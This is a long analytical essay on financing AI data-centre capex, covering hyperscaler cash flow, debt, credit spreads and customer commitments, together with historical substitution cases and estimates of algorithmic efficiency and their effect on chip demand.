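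The forecast was accurate, if slightly late. Advisor Perspectives, an investment news site, dates the crossing to the second quarter. According to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), in the third quarter four large cloud companies' cash capex rose 108% from a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%. Their combined free cash flow was about −$25 billion. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports free cash flow of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

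Free cash flow for a single quarter can be misleading. In this one, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of its own chips to sell, while late deliveries held down Microsoft's spending. Over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. But this twelve-month total had fallen by $88 billion since June, and another drop that size would make it negative.

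Analysts expect the gap to persist. In July The Next Web reported a Reuters analysis projecting that the five companies' annual capex will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by $340 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow for all five, and for SpaceX, in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue accelerates and capex growth slows in 2028, so the recovery depends partly on the spending trend ending.

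The table shows what happens if the trend continues. It starts with capex and operating cash flow both at $800 billion a year, roughly the third-quarter level, and extends Epoch AI's two growth rates.

| Years after crossing | Capex ($ billion a year) | Operating cash flow ($ billion a year) | Gap ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,360 | 984 | 376 |
| 2 | 2,312 | 1,210 | 1,102 |
| 3 | 3,930 | 1,489 | 2,442 |

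### Reserves and debt

Companies can cover a small gap from savings. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, enough to cover a shortfall as large as its third-quarter one every quarter for nearly ten years. Companies can also stop buying back their own shares, but the hyperscalers have already cut most of their buybacks, from $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives.

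Most of the additional money has come from borrowing. The five hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that new debt paid for 9% of their capex in the 2024 fiscal year and 32% in the year to mid-2026. They owed about $700 billion in total, and each company except Oracle owed no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. That is a low level of debt, and they could safely borrow a good deal more, but doubling their total debt would cover the gap in the table for less than two years.

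FactSet estimates that hyperscalers have also promised to pay about $820 billion on leases that aren't yet on their balance sheets. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, much longer than the chips in the buildings are likely to last. In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above speculative grade ("junk").

Lenders were still eager in the summer. Alphabet received about $115 billion of orders for the $25 billion of bonds it sold in August, though it had to offer higher yields (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*).

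By October lenders had become more cautious. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, and its yearly price is called the spread. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters report, gives record spreads of 2.88% for Oracle and more than 10% for CoreWeave. Spreads for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also hit records but remained much lower. A forecaster can convert a spread into an approximate chance of default:

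yearly probability of default = spread ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, as is usually assumed, Oracle's spread implies a 4.8% chance of default each year, or about 22% over five years. A 10% spread implies about 60% over five years. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes a press report with a similar figure for CoreWeave, whose five-year bond was yielding 15%, up from 10% in July. These estimates are probably too high, because sellers of default insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

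CoreWeave has rented out most of its capacity through 2027, but lenders doubt that its contracts will bring in enough cash to service nearly $50 billion of debt. A shortage of finance can therefore slow the growth of computing while customers are still waiting for chips. A hyperscaler with cheaper credit could take over some, but probably not all, of the projects that companies like CoreWeave can't fund.

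Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks AI capex may peak in 2026 or at least pause, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Most analysts disagree, and their consensus forecast for the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2027 is $1.04 trillion, about 42% more than the four plan to spend in 2026.

### New shares

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. In June Alphabet priced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest by any listed company. FactSet reports that only $44.75 billion of it, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI capex. The other $40 billion was a programme of gradual sales, mainly to cover tax on employees' shares. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, so the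 general-purpose part would have paid for about eleven weeks of capex at that rate.

A company also raises less from new shares when its share price is falling. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its third-quarter results, and Meta's fell 7%. Meta has nevertheless created a class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Anthropic found plenty of buyers for its initial public offering in November, which came to about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press.

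### Commitments from customers

Lenders are more willing to finance a data centre if a customer has already agreed to rent it. The strongest agreement is a take-or-pay contract, in which the customer pays for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay. About $70.7 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, including that first year, by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. That is 45% more than Anthropic's October run-rate revenue, so it can meet them only if it keeps growing, though it could grow much more slowly than it has so far.

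Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic is offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments, which would pass some of its risk to them.

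Suppose a developer has a take-or-pay contract that obliges it to pay a cloud company $50 billion a year for computing, which it expects to resell for $100 billion. If customers buy 30% less than expected, the developer's revenue falls to $70 billion but its bill stays the same, so the money left over falls by 60%, from $50 billion to $20 billion. If they buy 60% less, revenue is only $40 billion and the developer can't pay the bill without help from investors. If that help doesn't come, the loss falls on the cloud company and then on the lenders who financed its data centres. The contract therefore protects the cloud company against a moderate fall in demand, but not against the developer's failure.

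Much of the construction depends on such promises. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies borrow to build the capacity, using Anthropic's commitment as security. Alphabet, in turn, has $924 billion of purchase commitments to its own suppliers.

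Some large agreements can be cancelled long before they are due to end. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's owner, nearly $45 billion over three years for the use of xAI's Colossus computing, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At $1.25 billion a month, the payments for those 90 days, which are the only firm commitment, come to less than $4 billion. A forecaster who adds up announced deals should count only the spending that customers can't cancel.

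### The revenue that a year's capex must earn

To pay off an investment, its owner has to recover the purchase price, a return for investors and the cost of running the equipment. If revenue is the same every year, then:

required revenue per year = capex × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + running costs

Here n is the asset's useful life in years, and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The first term works like the payment on a mortgage.

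FactSet estimates that about 60% of hyperscalers' capex in 2026 is for computing equipment. At that share, TrendForce's $957 billion would comprise $574 billion of equipment and $383 billion of buildings and other long-lived assets. This example assumes that the long-lived assets will last 20 years and that running costs will be 5% of capex, or $48 billion a year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the capex would build about 25 gigawatts of data centres, whose electricity would cost about $15 billion a year at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. The remaining $33 billion of running costs would cover staff, repairs and insurance.

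The cost of capital varies greatly between companies. The $42 billion of notes from the chipmaker Broadcom that help pay Anthropic's chip rent carry 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). CoreWeave's bond yields 15%. The table shows the annual revenue that 2026's capex would need.

| Useful life of equipment | r = 6% | r = 9% | r = 15% |
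|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $296 billion | $317 billion | $361 billion |
| 4 years | $247 billion | $267 billion | $310 billion |
| 6 years | $198 billion | $218 billion | $261 billion |

All of these figures overstate what AI must earn, because some of the capex is for warehouses and ordinary servers.

The useful life of the chips matters more than the interest rate within this range. Hyperscalers generally assume five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry and others argue for three or four. FactSet thinks the market currently supports the longer estimate because Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips still rent and resell well, which it attributes partly to the shortage of computing.

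If the rental price of a chip falls by a fraction d each year, its first-year revenue has to be higher to make up for the later years:

first-year revenue = capex × (r + d) ÷ (1 − ((1 − d) ÷ (1 + r))ⁿ)

When price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, rents would normally fall about 23% a year. To recover its price over six years with a 9% cost of capital, the equipment bought in 2026 would then have to earn $210 billion in its first year, compared with $128 billion if rents stayed level. Adding buildings and running costs brings the total to $300 billion.

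Hyperscalers' recent revenue suggests that their 2025 capex is paying for itself. The nine companies in TrendForce's figures spent about $465 billion that year. Recovering that over a four-year life at 9% would take about $130 billion a year. On 王's figures, Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $71 billion a year earlier, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate. Some of the increase came from ordinary cloud services and some from AI developers spending their investors' money, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. For 2026's capex to pay for itself too, the next increase would have to be about 1.7 times as large.

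### The $600 billion question

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, published a simpler version of this calculation in an essay called *AI's $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them to include the cost of the rest of the data centre. He then doubled the total again, to $600 billion, to allow a 50% gross margin for the businesses that rent the computing. Even with a generous estimate of about $100 billion in AI revenue for technology companies, he found a $500 billion shortfall.

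The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's purchases have to generate over their lifetime, although many readers took it for an annual requirement. It becomes an annual requirement only if companies keep buying at the same rate until several years' worth of chips are in use at the same time.

Revenue has since grown much faster than Cahn's critics or supporters had reason to expect. OpenAI was then earning about $3.4 billion a year, and Cahn's $600 billion was roughly 180 times that. Doubling 2026's $957 billion of capex, which already includes the buildings, gives $1.9 trillion, about 18 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the third quarter's rate. At that rate, they would take in $600 billion in about five and a half years, close to the assumed life of the chips. But the same customers also have to pay for everything that companies bought in 2025 and 2026.

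Cahn warned that data-centre owners would have little power over prices and that chips would lose value quickly. So far, the shortage of 2026 has instead made older chips more expensive to rent. Cahn did not predict when spending would fall, and was right that the amount customers must eventually pay would keep increasing.

### A ceiling from the size of the economy

However willing investors are, spending on computing can't exceed what the world produces. If spending multiplies by g each year, then:

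years left = ln(maximum spending ÷ current spending) ÷ ln g

TrendForce forecasts that spending by nine cloud companies will grow 60% in 2027. If that rate continued through 2030, their annual spending would rise from $957 billion in 2026 to $6.3 trillion. That would be 5% of world output, which is about $125 trillion a year, approaching the 7.3% of British national income that railway building took at its peak. The table shows how long spending could grow from 2026 before reaching different ceilings.

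| Maximum spending | Years left at 30% growth | Years left at 60% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output ($2.5 trillion) | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 5% ($6.25 trillion) | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 10% ($12.5 trillion) | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| 26%, about equal to all investment in the world ($32.5 trillion) | 13.4 | 7.5 |

Nobody knows the right ceiling, but how long spending can keep growing does not depend much on it. If spending grows 60% a year, doubling the ceiling adds only about a year and a half. Growth in world output of 5% a year would extend the four years in the second row to about four and a half.

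Higher component prices push spending closer to its financing limit without adding computing. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise more than 90% in 2027 but shipments to rise about 36%, according to EconoTimes. These forecasts imply that the average server will cost about 40% more, though part of the increase pays for better performance.

Most published forecasts stay well below these ceilings. The research firm IDC expects spending on AI infrastructure to grow from $497 billion in 2026 to $1.21 trillion in 2030, or about 25% a year, according to 金融界's *机构：2026年AI基建支出料增长56%至4970亿美元 Arm架构取代x86成主流算力平台* (2026). Gartner, which uses a much broader definition, puts 2026 spending at $1.563 trillion and expects 53% growth in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The two 2026 totals differ by a factor of three, so a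 forecaster has to take the starting value and the growth rate from the same source.

### Could AI pay for its own growth?

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if total capex more than doubles every year. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

AI might raise economic output enough to finance further spending on computing. Epoch AI explored this possibility in 2025 with an economic model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In the model, investment buys computing and better methods, which let AI perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. In the standard version, economic growth exceeds 20% a year well before AI can do every task, and investors who foresee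 this spend far more than companies do today.

These results depend on strong assumptions. GATE assumes that enough computing and better methods will eventually automate every kind of work, but nobody knows how much computing that would take. The standard version also assumes that investors know what is coming, whereas real lenders are already nervous about Oracle. Epoch AI presents the model as a way to explore assumptions, not as a precise forecast.

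Many economists expect much smaller effects. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years, because it would profitably automate only a small share of tasks. He assumed modest capabilities, and his estimate now looks too low. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a stronger objection in 2017, arguing that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do everything else well. GATE includes such bottlenecks, but they disappear as AI learns the remaining tasks. So the disagreement is mostly about whether and how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything, including physical work.

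Even very fast economic growth would not sustain the present trend indefinitely. If world output grew 20% a year and capex 60%, capex would still reach 5% of output in about six and a half years. Such growth might matter mainly by persuading investors to accept a much higher ceiling on capex. If that ceiling were 50% of output, the trend could last more than 14 years. But at 60% growth the hyperscalers will need trillions of dollars by about 2029, and lenders will want to see the economic gains before then.

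### What happens if capex stops growing

Computing capacity would keep growing for years even if capex stayed level. Companies would still add chips every year, each dollar would buy more computing than the year before, and few chips in use today are near the end of their lives.

As in the earlier illustration, suppose the world adds 33 million H100e in 2026 and ends the year with 53 million. If spending then stays flat and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, additions rise to 43 million in 2027 and 94 million in 2030.

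| End of year | Stock with flat spending (million H100e) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 96 | 81% |
| 2028 | 152 | 58% |
| 2029 | 224 | 48% |
| 2030 | 318 | 42% |

If spending stayed flat, the stock would grow sixfold in four years, compared with about fortyfold if sales kept growing 2.5 times a year. Retirements would lower the flat-spending result only moderately, to about 265 million H100e at the end of 2030 if every chip lasted four years. If spending stayed flat and price-performance did not improve, the stock would eventually level off at the yearly additions multiplied by the life of a chip. For chips that last six years, that is about 198 million H100e, nearly four times the 2026 figure.

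Hyperscalers could also keep capex level without much outside finance. If capex stayed at $800 billion a year and operating cash flow grew 23% a year from the same level, cash flow would exceed capex by about $400 billion a year after two years. At the third quarter's growth rate of 10.4%, the surplus would be about $175 billion. A shortage of finance alone is therefore more likely to slow capex growth than to cause a large fall. A large fall would probably require customers to cut their spending on AI as well, which would both reduce cash flow and make lenders more cautious.

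## Checking what could replace more computing

Even companies with willing customers and lenders could buy fewer chips if they found another way to supply the same AI. Whether that would make a forecast wrong depends on what the forecast measures. Tube computers disappeared after transistors replaced vacuum tubes in new machines around 1960, but computing per dollar kept rising because transistors did the same job more cheaply. When clock speeds later stalled, parallel chips helped keep it rising. A forecaster who counts operations can treat such replacements as part of the trend.

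LED lamps, by contrast, reduced the electricity households used for lighting. They give the same light as old-fashioned bulbs for about a sixth of the electricity, and households didn't want six times as much light. In AI, a switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's wouldn't affect the growth of computing, because both are counted in H100e. But a method that lets developers supply the same AI with a sixth of the operations could reduce chip sales in the same way that LEDs reduced electricity use.

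### The Fisher-Pry model

John Fisher and Robert Pry, of General Electric, published the standard model of replacement in 1971. They assumed that the ratio of the new technology's sales to the old one's multiplies by the same factor every year:

f ÷ (1 − f) = e^(b × (t − t₀))

Here f is the new technology's share of the market, t₀ is the year that share reaches 50%, and b sets how fast it grows. The share follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

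Suppose a new kind of AI chip has 5% of sales in one year and 10% two years later. The ratio of new-chip sales to old-chip sales rises from 0.053 to 0.111, so b is ln(0.111 ÷ 0.053) ÷ 2, or 0.37. The new chip will then take another 5.9 years to reach 50% and 5.9 more to reach 90%. Small errors in early data change the forecast a good deal. If the first share was really 6%, the chip will take another 7.9 years to reach 50%, instead of 5.9.

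Fisher and Pry fitted the model to 17 replacements. The time from a 10% to a 90% share ranged from about 8 years, for detergent replacing soap in Japan, to nearly 60 years, for synthetic fibres. They argued that once a replacement has gained a few percent of the market, it will normally run to completion. Some of their own cases later stalled or reversed. Margarine was replacing butter in 1971, but by the mid-2000s Americans were again eating more butter than margarine. Synthetic rubber stalled, partly because radial tyres need natural rubber.

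The model also describes only market shares. If an old technology falls from the whole market to a fifth of it while the market grows tenfold, its sales still double. And a forecaster can't use the model until the replacement has begun, so it can't help predict the changes that are hardest to foresee.

### Grosch's law and the microprocessor

In the early 1950s the computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. A $10 million machine would then do 100 times the work of a $1 million one, so it made sense to buy the largest computer and share it. Measurements in the 1960s broadly fit this rule, although some critics suspected that IBM's pricing explained the pattern as much as engineering did.

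The microprocessor reversed the cost advantage of large computers. Under Grosch's law, a thousand computers costing $10,000 each should together do a thousandth of the work of one $10 million mainframe. But factories could make microprocessors by the million, and small machines became cheaper per operation. In 1985 Phillip Ein-Dor found that the law still held among computers of similar size but failed when small machines were compared with large ones.

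Louis Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993, wrote in a memoir that mainframe revenue had been $13 billion in 1990 and was on course for less than $7 billion in 1993. IBM responded by cutting the price of a unit of mainframe processing from $63,000 to less than $2,500 over seven years. World computing capacity grew quickly throughout this period. A forecaster who expected that growth to come from ever larger mainframes would have predicted total capacity correctly but badly misjudged IBM's business.

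An equivalent change in AI would move work from data centres to phones and laptops. That could cut hyperscalers' purchases without cutting the world's computing by as much. For now, data centres have a strong advantage because one expensive chip can serve many users at once, while a laptop's chip is idle for most of the day.

### Ethereum's change of September 2022

Until 2022 the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people called miners to secure its records by running enormous numbers of trial calculations, mostly on graphics chips. On 15 September 2022 its developers switched to a system in which participants instead deposit currency that they lose if they cheat. Ethereum's electricity use fell by more than 99.9% almost at once.

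Just before the change, miners were making about 900 trillion trials a second. A popular Nvidia graphics card, the RTX 3080, could make about 100 million, so the network's output matched that of roughly nine million such cards, though the actual number of cards was different because some miners used specialised machines. Other cryptocurrencies were far too small to use all this equipment profitably.

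Nvidia's revenue from gaming chips, which included many of the cards that miners bought, was 51% lower in the quarter ending in October 2022 than a year earlier. The end of Ethereum mining explains only part of that fall, because cryptocurrency prices had already collapsed and the pandemic boom in gaming was over. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 31% over the same period, and the AI boom soon made the loss of the miners minor by comparison. CoreWeave, founded in 2017 to mine Ethereum, had already started renting chips to other users.

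Replacing a physical product takes years because factories have to make the new one and owners wear out the old, but Ethereum's developers only had to change software. A forecaster could not have used the Fisher-Pry model to anticipate the switch, because the new method's share of the work went from zero to 100% in one step. The plan was public from Ethereum's early days, but the developers postponed it for years, so a forecaster could have known the switch was coming but not its date.

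### Data-centre electricity

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet was causing a surge in electricity use. They estimated that computers and related equipment used about 13% of American electricity, and thought the digital economy could take half of the grid's output within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory soon found that the share was about 3%. The forecast therefore started about four times too high, apart from any error in its growth rate.

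Computing did grow enormously, but so did its efficiency. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in the journal Science in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. The relationship is:

growth in electricity use = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency

Efficiency must have risen about 6.1-fold, or 25% a year. Computing grew at nearly the same rate, so no one could have told from electricity use alone how fast either was growing.

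That balance didn't last. American data centres used about 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab, growth of 18% a year. Anyone who extended the flat line from 2018 was therefore wrong within five years, even though Huber and Mills had been wrong for two decades. Some of the earlier savings could happen only once. Companies had moved work out of inefficient office server rooms, put several programs on servers that used to run one, and cut the electricity spent on cooling. They then added AI servers, which draw far more power. Masanet and colleagues had expected known improvements to absorb about one more doubling of computing, which at least gave them a date by which to check again.

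### How quickly AI methods are improving

The efficiency that matters most for chip purchases is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by first putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

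capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size, so their scores can be used to estimate k separately from b. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

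Most of the uncertainty is in k. The first two Llama families gave yearly gains of about 5 and 4 times, and the third gave 20. The full range is 1 to 50 times, so the central guess of sixfold is very uncertain. Epoch AI, where three of the researchers work, also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it overall.

The central estimates are at least consistent with each other. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability, each year. Better methods add another 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the 0.55 a year by which the best models improved. On these estimates, methods and compute contributed about equally, and a developer that kept its compute fixed would have fallen about half a year further behind its rivals each year.

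Estimates are higher for catching up with a capability already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tracks the least training compute any model has needed to match each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025, that compute fell 16-fold a year by the median across levels and 60-fold a year by a weighted average. The forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

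Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, explains part of the difference between catching up and leading. The smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. A company can save a great deal by distilling, but only after another developer has paid for the frontier model.

Other estimates are much lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times per year. The largest of these models used only 10¹⁹ operations, and some improvements help mainly in large models,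 so the result probably understates the gains at the frontier.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) arrives at a similar rate from a single comparison. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat, a small open model with the same score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, costs about $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, which leaves a 100-fold saving, or again 1.9 times a year. The essay also splits the remainder into data, learning methods and engineering, but this split is admittedly guesswork.

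| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, without distillation | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods at each date | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to match an existing capability | 16–60× |
| Patel and Han | Small models with public data and methods | 1.9× |
| Nanochat and GPT-2 | One old level of capability, after hardware savings | 1.9× |

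Improvements that work better at large scale make these numbers even harder to compare. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The extra 30% came from using better methods and more compute together, and it would disappear if compute stopped growing.

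A forecaster can also count the same saving twice. If engineers rewrite their software so that a new chip reaches its advertised speed, the saving could be counted under either better methods or better hardware. Multiplying a rate for algorithmic efficiency by a rate for price-performance overstates progress if both rates include that saving.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure is about five times what GPT-4 is thought to have used in 2022 and about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The Claude figure includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong,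 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, because the claim covers only most of the models.

Jared Kaplan attributes the growth in capability over recent years mainly to better algorithms. In a post covered by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research.

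This weakens forecasts that use the largest training run as a measure of capability, but it has little direct effect on how many chips Anthropic buys. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e. They could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days at a fifth of their rated peak, using less than 1% of a year's capacity. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments, generating training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

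### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had released another measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured its models' pretraining loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

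In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as 4 to 10 times.

More compute also lowers the loss, but under the usual scaling laws each further tenfold increase lowers it by less, so the decline should slow if compute grows steadily. Compute must have grown much faster than before, or methods must have improved faster, or both, for the decline to speed up this much. OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

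A delay may also partly explain the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and a large stock of unused computing capacity took effect within months. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

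The losses of Anthropic's models also began falling faster, which makes a pure measurement error less likely. According to 机器之心's figures, they fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's, and the last figure is for an unreleased model. The two companies use different test data, so only the changes in their losses are comparable.

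Loss also doesn't measure much of what customers pay for. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index during 2026. The loss data therefore make it more likely that efficiency is improving faster than before, but they don't justify raising the sixfold estimate.

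### Whether efficiency lowers or raises purchases

Suppose better methods multiply the amount of AI a chip can supply by s each year. For customers this works like a fall in the price of computing, so the elasticity formula applies with one change. They also need fewer chips for each unit of AI, which gives:

growth in compute bought = growth in A × s^(ε − 1)

As before, A is the strength of demand and ε is the elasticity. The table shows the effect of efficiency alone, with A unchanged. A threefold gain is about what Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for running models of a fixed quality, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

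| Elasticity | Compute bought if efficiency triples | Compute bought if efficiency rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58× | 0.41× |
| 1 | 1× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 1.7× | 2.4× |

The short-run estimates from OpenRouter were close to 1 for individual sellers and probably lower for the whole market. Taken alone, they suggest that greater efficiency would leave purchases roughly level or reduce them. But the formula holds A fixed, and better methods usually raise it. Besides improving efficiency, they produce models that can do work no earlier model could do at any price, which creates new demand.

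Efficiency is likely to reduce purchases of computing if most customers already have models good enough for their tasks, just as most homes already had enough light when LEDs arrived. Ramp's finding that businesses are steering employees towards cheaper models is a sign of this. Purchases could also fall if developers stopped competing to have the best model, because they would then have less reason to spend the savings on research. There is little sign that developers are stopping.

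Purchases are likely to rise if a lower price or a more reliable model would make many more uses worthwhile to customers, and if chips freed from one task can do another. Ethereum's miners didn't meet the second condition because they had no other profitable use for most of their equipment. AI chips are much more flexible, since a developer can move them from serving users to research within days.

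### DeepSeek and the record since 2025

The best natural experiment so far began in December 2024, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model called V3. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. That figure leaves out research, experiments and staff, so the whole project cost far more. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of broadly similar ability released five months earlier, took about 31 million chip-hours on the closely related H100, roughly eleven times as many as V3's final run.

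In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors evidently expected developers to need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox and predicted that cheaper AI would be used much more.

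Purchases then rose faster than either side had reason to expect. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, when analysts had forecast about 20%, and the world's stock of AI chips tripled. DeepSeek was very efficient but still wanted more computing, which also fitted Nadella's view better than the market's. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, not a lack of money.

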